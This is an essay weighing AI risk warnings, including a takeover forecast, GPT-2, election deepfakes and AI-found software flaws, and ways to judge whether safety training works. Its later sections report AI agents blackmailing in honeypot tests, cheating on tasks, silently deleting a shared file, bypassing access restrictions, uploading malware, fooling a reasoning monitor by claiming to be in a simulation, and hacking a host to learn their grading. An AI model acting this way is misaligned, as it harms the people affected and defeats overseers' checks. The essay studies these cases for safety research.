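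The intermediate signs are weaker evidence. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as saying that the past three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad. One of his examples is from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on a public software site, then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. The incident is good evidence that such a system can deceive people to complete a task. It would be better evidence for an AI takeover if Christiano had said in advance which incidents to expect and which ones the sceptics' view ruled out.

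Suppose development continues at full speed and November 2029 arrives without a takeover. Christiano's 50% would get a score of 0.25, while a sceptic who had said 1% would get 0.0001. The sceptic deserves the better score. But even if Christiano's estimate was right, there was a 50% chance of no takeover by then. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give Christiano about a 34% chance of being right.

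If governments do slow development, the coin-flip prediction goes untested. Christiano gave no number for that case. If we invent a figure of 15%, a quiet 2029 would lower the same person's estimate only from 50% to 46%. He also did not say how to measure whether development had slowed, so by 2029 his supporters may be claiming that it had while his critics deny it. People could avoid much of that argument by agreeing on a measure now.

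The kind of AI that existed by then would also matter. Christiano told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down.

| The world in late 2029, with no takeover | What the quiet would suggest |
|---|---|
| Full speed, but no superintelligence | Christiano was probably wrong about how fast AI would advance. Whether a superintelligence would seize control is still unknown. |
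| Superintelligence in wide use, with little effort to control it | This would be the strongest evidence against the warning. |
| Superintelligence in wide use, with a great effort to control it | Either the effort worked or the danger was smaller than he thought. |
| Governments slowed development | The main forecast went untested. |

The second row has its own difficulty. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's point that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour. If so, good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It also gives people who issue warnings a permanent excuse, because any well-behaved system might be hiding a bad goal. To test that claim, researchers could train systems to hide a bad goal and measure how often their tools detect it. If the tools nearly always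 succeed on those systems and find nothing in the ones people actually use, the excuse becomes much weaker.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms right now. Stopping would leave his forecast untested. If they do stop and nothing happens, some people will call him an alarmist, and the squared-error score won't help him.

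If they don't, and he responds to a quiet 2029 by giving the same coin-flip odds for the next three years, the second warning should get less credence than the first. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the warning would be down to about 20% after six quiet years at full speed, and to 11% after nine. Even 11% would be a lot for a danger of this size. Although Israelis had good reason to take Sadat less seriously after each "year of decision" passed without an attack, he attacked in October 1973.

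## Were AI warnings that came to little mistaken, or acted on in time?

Christiano's forecast has years to run, but four other warnings about AI already have outcomes. In each case somebody took precautions and the worst did not happen. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use its text-writing model GPT-2 for propaganda and spam. Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected a wave of deepfakes, realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit flaws in most of the world's important software. That October, engineers rushed to repair PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites.

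### GPT-2 and the copies nobody held back

GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, which was new in February 2019. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It said the model could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and automate social media abuse, spam and phishing. It also hoped to give people time to discuss what such systems might do. Headlines soon called the model too dangerous to release, though OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment, admitted that it might be the wrong one, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

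OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, while its staff watched online forums for misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, they reported discussion of misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out, although skilled government propagandists would have been the hardest to spot. In a survey included in the report, people rated the credibility of news stories the models had written, giving the full model 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size 6.72. Because the smaller version had been public since August, withholding the full one until November can't have prevented much.

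Others were also releasing similar models. Two days after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published their own copy of the full model. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, and in October Google released one with 11 billion parameters, which it had designed for tasks such as translation and summarising, not for writing freely.

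These models show what happened without restrictions on access, and so does GPT-2 itself after November 2019, when anyone could download it. People did show that abuse was possible. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of the comments, and he then told the officials what he had done. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a larger open model on posts from a notoriously offensive forum and let it write thousands of posts there. But these were a demonstration and a stunt, and the flood of machine-written propaganda that people had feared from GPT-2 did not follow.

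Better defences probably don't explain why GPT-2 was little used for propaganda. OpenAI published a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but few readers or websites used such a tool. Its 2023 detector for newer models caught only 26% of machine-written text, and the company withdrew it within months. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2's text drifted off topic too often to be worth a propagandist's time when people could write lies cheaply themselves. Even far better models have given propagandists only modest gains. In May 2024 OpenAI reported shutting down five covert influence campaigns that had used its systems, none of which had reached much of an audience through them.

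The warning about GPT-2 was mostly mistaken, and the staged release prevented little. In the first worked example, seeing no harm when nothing had been done to prevent it cut belief in a danger from 50% to 9%, and GPT-2 after its full release in November 2019 is closest to that case. The decision to delay is easier to defend than the forecast, because nobody yet knew how people would use such a model and the nine-month wait only inconvenienced researchers somewhat.

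### The elections that were supposed to drown in deepfakes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum expected AI to make the problem worse, and warned that false content could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI content. Neither the Forum nor Schmidt said how many deepfakes would prove them right, or how many votes the deepfakes would change, so their forecasts are hard to score.

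Soon afterward, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in automated calls were illegal without the recipient's consent. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

In February, 20 technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to work on ways to label and detect deceptive election content, and to deal with it when it appeared on their platforms. The accord was voluntary and set no penalties.

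After the elections, several groups reviewed how AI had been used. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. In 39 of them, nobody had intended to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have produced the deceptive cases without AI at modest cost, such as by hiring an impressionist. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together, and found no evidence that any had changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections,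 politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated around major elections.

These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed. A convincing recording shared in private messages might never reach a fact-checker, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. But a fake has to reach many people to swing a national election, and the more people see it, the more likely someone is to expose it. The counts probably missed plenty of small cases but few large ones.

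OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election, and Meta said its image generator had refused 590,000. Many of those people probably wanted a joke, and anyone who was serious could use another tool. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked four leading image generators for election disinformation early in 2024, they produced it in 41% of tests. Six voice-cloning tools produced convincing fakes of politicians in 80% of tests. In August, X, which had signed the accord, offered its users an image generator that would draw the candidates doing almost anything.

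Safeguards with gaps that wide cannot explain why deepfakes had so little effect. Low demand for them is a better explanation. A misleading caption on an old photograph costs nothing, and people who already dislike a candidate do not need a realistic video. The News Literacy Project, an educational charity, found that such simple fakes were about seven times as common as AI-generated ones in the American election. The warnings may also have slightly reduced the effect of deepfakes by making voters and journalists quicker to doubt a suspicious recording. Nobody has measured that effect, and it would have to be very large to account for the gap between the forecasts and the counts.

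Fakes were better in later elections. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video imitating the national broadcaster's news programme showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. The case is a good test of the danger in that the fake was realistic and well timed, but Connolly's lead was so large that she would have won even if the fake had been fairly effective.

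Political parties had also begun to publish deepfakes under their own names. That same month, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee posted an artificial video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying words he had really spoken to a print journalist. Ahead of Hungary's 2026 election, the prime minister's political director shared a fake video of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, talking about cutting pensions. The Munich accord was a poor defence against this because it was designed mainly to counter deceivers who would hide their identity.

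### Mythos and the queue of unrepaired flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser it tried, including a 27-year-old flaw in a system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partners access so that they could repair important software before other AI developers had a model as capable.

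Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* of a "Vulnpocalypse", in which AI would find and exploit software flaws faster than people could fix them. He called it a Y2K-level moment. He expected more trouble from the tens of thousands of organisations that are slow to install fixes, or don't know what software they are running, than from code that hadn't been fixed.

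Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in their own software. Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
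| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious among those checked | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws disclosed to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired so far | 75 |

Security firms outside Anthropic did most of the checking, so these numbers are more convincing than the announcement in April. Many of the flaws were real, but the model often overrated them, since more than a third of those it rated serious turned out to be minor or not flaws at all.

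Someone who thought Mythos was hype could add that Anthropic sells AI, and that the model failed one important test. It found a number of flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, but after several thousand scans it had not been able to use any of them to break in from another computer. Mogull took this as proof that years of dull defensive engineering had paid off. But the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws found with Mythos in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Mozilla had to repair the flaws itself, so it had little reason to inflate the number.

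The repairs cannot explain why no catastrophe followed that spring. By late May, maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws disclosed to them and about 1% of all the flaws the model had rated serious. Anthropic points out that the usual 90-day period for fixes had barely begun and that some fixes had probably gone uncounted. But it admits that the volunteers who maintain much of this software were overwhelmed and that some had asked it to slow down.

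Restricting access may have helped more in those first weeks, because attackers could not use Mythos while the flaws were still open. The advantage did not last long. In August the security firm Calif found one of the PHP flaws with a model it describes as generally available. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that by October other companies had made similar advances, including in models that anyone can download.

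The long-run value of Glasswing depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws, which the counts don't measure. Suppose a set of programs contains 10,000 serious flaws, defenders repair 1,000 of them, and attackers would otherwise have found 100. If both sides search at random, defenders will have repaired only about 10 of those 100. But if both use similar AI models, which tend to find the same flaws first, the overlap might be 60, and the same number of repairs would prevent six times as many attacks.

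Some recent cases suggest that the overlap is large. Researchers at Wiz, Google's security company, independently found the PHP flaws within weeks of Calif. The security researcher Shubham Shah says his team had also found a much-publicised flaw in the Java language by 22 September, but did not report it. However, a flaw is more likely to become famous if several teams find it, so these well-known cases may overstate the overlap.

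There is less evidence about attacks since April than about flaws. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, reports that a record 5,461 software flaws became public in the week of 12 October, more than 15 times the weekly average in 2020. That number reflects how hard people are looking for flaws, and it would rise even if attackers did nothing. A better sign of danger is that Mogull's reassurance about Linux partly no longer holds. In late October Anthropic said that Claude had written a working attack that takes control of some Linux servers through the way they handle network connections. Linux's developers had fixed the flaw on 5 October, but four weeks later Ubuntu, one of the most widely used versions for servers, had still not released the fix to its users.

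### PHP2Shell, the emergency that mostly did not arrive

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. They had been in PHP since at least 2012. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody repaired them because nobody could find a way to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that a small team of PHP's maintainers had known. A warning in 2024 would have looked like a false alarm. The code did not change over the next two years, but people learned how to attack it with help from AI.

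Calif found the first flaw in August, during an audit that OpenAI was paying for (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The companies involved kept quiet for two months while PHP's maintainers prepared repairs. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that it worked with partners such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, to have protections ready before the announcement.

The PHP flaws stayed secret for about two months, but word got out early, in the final days. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process broke down "at the moment of truth", whereas Whittaker says the secrecy largely held. Both descriptions are fair. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's cyber agency advised organisations to take systems offline. Finland shut down government websites, the Dutch parliament's site went offline, and Japanese banks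 and airlines suspended services. PHP published the repairs on 21 October.

Attackers had started four days earlier (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen an attempt succeed. A vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected, and that planners had expected attackers to move much faster (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

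Ordinary patching was far too slow to explain that first quiet day. Ward writes that the security company Qualys counted 167 million copies of PHP on its customers' systems, and that twelve hours after the announcement the customers had updated about one in a thousand. The big web hosts had received their patches early, and filters like Cloudflare's may have stopped many attempts, but a great many servers were still exposed.

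Security researchers had an unusually good comparison group because they run decoy servers, deliberately left unprotected to see what attackers do. By 26 October, one laboratory's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher, at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoys, which he had set up to make the attack easier. If careful preparation had been the only thing holding attackers back, unprotected decoys everywhere should have fallen quickly. The difficulty of the attack was therefore the main thing holding them back in the first few days. "We lucked out", wrote the security analyst Adrian Sanabria, who thought it was only a matter of time before criminals caught up.

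On 25 October, an attacker whom researchers suspect of links to China used PHP2Shell and another flaw to take over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker had drawn up a list of 240 targets and appears to have used AI to write the tools. The attack happened a day before experts said they knew of no successful attack on a real organisation, and researchers published their findings on 28 October.

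Reports can be wrong in the other direction too. The security company Palo Alto Networks had blamed PHP2Shell for a break-in at a European government agency, but withdrew the claim on 25 October because it could not confirm how the attacker got in. The next day, the US cyber agency listed both flaws as exploited (Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

The repairs probably mattered more after the first week than during it. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had built working attacks but did not publish their methods. The head of Trail of Bits said his firm's attack worked on ordinary servers with normal settings. Since two companies had managed it, criminals could plausibly have done so within weeks, but they could not have used it on servers repaired by then. On 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack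 Path*, reported a new flaw that reopened the route the repairs had closed. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether October had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

### Too little alarm, or too much?

Bryan Ward, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, thinks the public heard too little about PHP2Shell. He says that reporting a breach but not the repair that could have stopped it is like reporting a hurricane's damage but never its forecast. In March 2017 the developers of Struts, a tool for building websites, repaired a serious flaw. Two months later attackers used the flaw to steal data on 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, which had not installed the repair. None of the national news outlets Ward tracked had published a story about the repair, but the breach took up a median of 16 in every 1,000 of their stories. In the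 eight days after PHP2Shell became public, CNN, Fox News, NPR and USA Today published 5,610 stories, and nine of them mentioned PHP2Shell or that week's other major flaws.

Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, makes the opposite complaint. He agrees that people should fix flaws like PHP2Shell, but objects to publicising them as emergencies when they are too hard to use in mass attacks. He writes that once the mainstream media cover a flaw, the people who defend company networks have to respond, and he fears that they will respond more slowly to something truly dangerous. He would save the alarm for flaws that are easy to exploit and likely to lead to mass break-ins, such as Log4Shell, the December 2021 flaw in a widely used logging tool.

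Ward and Shah are partly talking about different audiences. Ward counted general news in the United States, where hardly anybody was raising the alarm. Shah is describing security staff, who had to deal with government alerts, the trade press and worried managers, as well as papers such as the Guardian. Nine stories in 5,610 are too few to make American television a likely cause of the staff's lost weekends.

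Ward's best example, Struts, is weakened by his having chosen it because of what happened afterwards. Thousands of other repairs in 2017 were not followed by a famous breach, and an editor could not easily tell which one mattered. Ward grants that most flaws interest only specialists, and he suggests relying on rare warnings. One is the threat level of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer monitoring service that had raised it only ten times since 2010. It went up in October mainly because of PHP2Shell. The previous time was the month of Log4Shell, so the Storm Center and Shah agree about only one of the two emergencies.

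Shah's test also has a gap: it covers only mass break-ins, and a spy who wants to get into 25 particular servers does not need an attack that works everywhere. By that test, PHP2Shell was not worth dropping everything for, which was probably right for a small shop's website but wrong for the organisations whose firewalls the attacker was targeting.

Nobody has measured the fatigue that worries him, and studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people stop responding. The publicity may also have helped. Sanabria hoped that the hype had won defenders the support they needed to make repairs, and a vice-president at the security company Optiv told Alspach that company boards had been listening since Mythos. Her view deserves somewhat less weight because Optiv benefits commercially when boards listen. OpenAI also had an interest, since it was promoting its own security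 programme when it called PHP2Shell one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory. Calif, which had found the flaw, said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the AI model.

More precise warnings would largely answer both complaints. In Between The Hacks' *Black October*, the security writer Chuck Davis objects to the single message "patch everything immediately" because it lumps together how bad a flaw is, how easy it is to exploit and who is exposed to it. He points out that an attacker could not break into every website that uses PHP. A hurricane forecast gives a stretch of coast and a time of arrival. With a similarly specific warning in October, organisations with firewalls or websites open to the internet would have known to act that day, and everyone else to act that month.

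### Which of the four warnings prevented anything?

| Warning | What happened where the precaution was missing | Evidence that the precaution prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Copies, larger models and the full release led to demonstrations but no flood of propaganda | Very weak |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | Many tools still made fakes on request, and the fakes had little visible effect | Weak |
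| Mythos, 2026 | Most of the flaws found were still open in May, and attackers gained similar tools later in the year | Fair for flaws that people repaired, weak for restricting access |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Some decoys fell, and so did at least 25 real servers | Good for repairs after the first week, weak for the first few days |

The evidence is better for the two software warnings because they were about specific faults. Anyone with the skill could test whether a flaw in PHP was real, just as engineers before 2000 could set a clock forward to see what failed. The warnings about GPT-2 and deepfakes were about what people would choose to do with a new tool, and the forecasters overestimated how many propagandists wanted one. Each repaired fault also leaves its own record of what was prevented, which makes it easier to judge than an election that passes without trouble, since that is a single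 event with many possible causes.

Even for PHP2Shell, nobody knows how many break-ins the repairs prevented. Researchers can still estimate it by running some decoy servers on the old version of PHP and others on the repaired one, then counting how many of each attackers take over in the next year.

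## How can we tell whether AI safety work has worked?

AI assistants usually do what people ask and refuse to help with serious crimes. Many researchers had expected systems this capable to be harder to control, and they disagree about why things have mostly gone well. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that current systems are nice and somewhat naive, unlike the schemers described in older theories. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he thinks the hard part is still to come.

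Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a detailed case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025 he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues because developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on tests of their code and blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. Leike now says that the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic added some fairly simple safety training after he wrote it, and from September 2025 its new models almost never chose blackmail in those scenarios.

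He may be too hard on himself. The company changed its training in the meantime, so a memo about what would happen without the change could still have been right.

People can agree that alignment happens "by default" and still disagree about how models would behave without safety training. The assistants people use have all had some, so an optimist who says this usually means that the ordinary amount is enough, not that models would behave well with none. One can also believe, as Leike does, that alignment has been easier than feared and that it took work.

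People who say AI safety work has succeeded may mean that researchers see fewer faults in tests, that AI does less harm in use, or that the work averted a catastrophe. Tests have produced plenty of evidence for the first claim, but that evidence does not necessarily support the other two.

### Training the same model twice

An AI developer can copy a model, give only one copy the safety training, and put both through the same test. The copy without the training is an untreated comparison that faces exactly the same danger. Neither Italy in 1999 nor Sweden in 2020 could provide such a comparison, and nobody can rerun March 2020 in Britain without the lockdown.

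In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this method to find out how to stop Anthropic's models from resorting to blackmail. In the blackmail test, the model handles email for a fictional organisation. It learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In two other tests, it can sabotage a competitor's research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

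The experiment started with Claude Sonnet 4. Its initial training on text had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so that text could not have described the test. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs across the three honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training and repeated the tests.

| Extra training | Runs with misbehaviour |
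|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of examples in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

Copying good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Examples that included the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The advice set was the most efficient, reaching about 1% with 3 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 85 million. Its result is also the most reassuring, because its examples did not look like the tests. In them, a human has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, while in the honeypot tests the AI has to act.

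An AI model had written the advice for the successful training in several stages, and Kutasov and colleagues next tested the effect of removing individual stages. When they left out the stage that improved the questions, misbehaviour rose only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out the final stage, in which the model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude, raised it to 19%. The full process had lowered misbehaviour by about 21 percentage points, but training without the rewriting lowered it by only three. A company that trained its model on unrevised advice could truthfully say it had done ethics training even if the training had barely reduced misbehaviour.

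Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit to find out whether a copy had learned to behave well or only to pass the tests. In the audit, one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the results. The copy trained on advice did best. Training on imitation honeypots improved the honeypot scores but not the audit results. Such training is risky because developers lose a way of detecting misalignment without removing much of it. Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

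These ablations are strong evidence that particular kinds of training reduce particular faults. They don't show what a model with no safety training would do, because Sonnet 4 had already received Anthropic's usual training, and the 22% was what remained after it. An assistant without safety training is hard even to define, because a model fresh from its initial training only continues the text it is given, and the training that turns it into an assistant also teaches it how an assistant behaves.

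Some other experiments did begin that early. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs before turning it into an assistant, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had worried Leike.

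A developer can also remove material from a model's training data. Suppose a hypothetical company removes material about cyberattacks, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test, while a copy trained on all the data scores 90%. If the company's previous model scored 30%, the removal prevented 10 points of a 60-point improvement, or a sixth. This measure might not achieve much more than that, because some hacking skill presumably comes from ordinary programming, which the company would want the model to keep.

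Such a result would show that the model had become somewhat worse at hacking, but it would be weak evidence of how many attacks that prevents, because criminals who fail against one target can try another. If the company let people download the model, anyone with enough computing power could train a copy on the missing material. Outside researchers could do this to see how quickly the score recovered. If a few days of training restored it, the measure would have been only a small obstacle to a serious attacker.

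### Why some companies' models cheat less

Outsiders can't usually run ablations on a company's best models, but they can compare the finished products. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had to free up space on a shared computer system. It deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

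*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates that ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

Cheating rates vary widely between models from the same company, so a gap between an OpenAI model and a Google model is weak evidence that OpenAI's safety work is far better. Google also made Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in only 8.0% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5. Outsiders also don't know exactly what safety training each model received. They are in the same position as people who compared Italy with the United States after Y2K without knowing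 how much repair work Italy had paid for.

Differences in ability may explain part of the gap. Suppose two models are equally inclined to cheat, and do so whenever they cannot do a task honestly. If the stronger model gets stuck on 1% of the tasks and the weaker one on 60%, their cheating rates will be 1% and 60%. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, so this could have affected Gemini 3.8 Flash's result. Ability could also distort the comparison the other way if stronger models cheat in ways the graders miss. A fairer comparison would use some tasks every model can do honestly and some that none can.

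The wording of the instructions matters too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Cheating by the same models fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions told them to solve the exercises legitimately, listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheats would fail. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to. Gray Swan's rankings could therefore change with different wording, even if every model received the same new instructions.

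The number of cheating cases found also depends on how thoroughly people check. Kouremetis's study audited all 1,518 records individually. In its basic version, 37.1% of the successful results involved cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of the records from one hacking benchmark. The two figures cover different models and count different things, but the hundredfold gap is still a reason not to trust a low number without knowing how thoroughly someone checked.

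A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Google's newest models were among the best in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The two companies with the least cheating in Gray Swan's test also did less well elsewhere. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises, all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

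Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has some interest in both alarming and pleasing them. The tracker is still useful to people choosing a model, because they want to know which agent is less likely to delete a colleague's file and can leave researchers to work out why.

### What got past the safeguards

Even careful tests miss rare faults, because people use AI far more than anyone tests it. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A thousand test runs would have a 90% chance of finding nothing, but if customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, it would cause harm about 1,000 times daily. Failures in actual use are therefore an important check on the claim that safety work has reduced harm.

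Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four things that Claude did on real computer systems and should not have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the web pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude could not finish its task as instructed and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped.

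The company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

Anthropic describes the effects of these actions as minimal. Someone who doubts the danger can point out that the safeguards failed and very little happened, while someone who worries about it can reply that Claude broke rules even during routine tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. Both are right, but the report shows only that Claude's habit of pushing past restrictions is not confined to fictional blackmail plots. It is harder to say how often this happens without knowing how many times Claude met a similar obstacle and stopped.

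A more serious set of incidents shows how much that missing number matters. In September Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

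The investigators searched about 481 million records of the company's models at work and found no other cases as bad as the four incidents. Those incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in every 69 million records. The rate was this low mostly because the models rarely had the opportunity to cause such harm. Hardly any of the records involved a model that was trying to hack something, was connected to the internet by mistake and could not reach its goal any other way. When Anthropic built a simulation of that situation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

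Leike's optimism had rested partly on automated audits, which he called very imperfect but the best measure available. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that its models could misbehave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real. The incidents show that a model with a good audit score could still behave dangerously in situations the auditors had not thought of, though they don't refute the finding that alignment improved during 2025.

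AI investigators can restart an incident from the middle, whereas historians cannot replay May 1973 to see how often Egypt would have attacked. One of the models, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into other people's accounts and then stopped when it identified them as real. When the investigators ran the model again from various points before the end, it carried on attacking in most of the new runs, so the good ending may have been luck rather than good judgement.

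The investigators could also check whether missing safeguards would have helped. The models in the exercises had run without the cyberattack filters that Anthropic applies to its public products. When run on the records, those filters would have blocked the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst one because Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

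Replaying incidents in this way gives good evidence that a safeguard can reduce harm in use. To measure how much harm it prevents, a company could run a new filter for a while without letting it block anything, record what it would have blocked, and then check how many of those actions turned out badly. Like hiding a hospital's alerts from its staff, this test allows harm that might have been prevented, so it is acceptable when the risk is deleted files but not when people could die.

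In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) draw a different lesson from that summer. Their main example is an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Many safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, while security specialists saw a company that had not secured its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the specialists and argue that known methods of control, which limit what an agent can do regardless of its intentions, would have prevented the incident.

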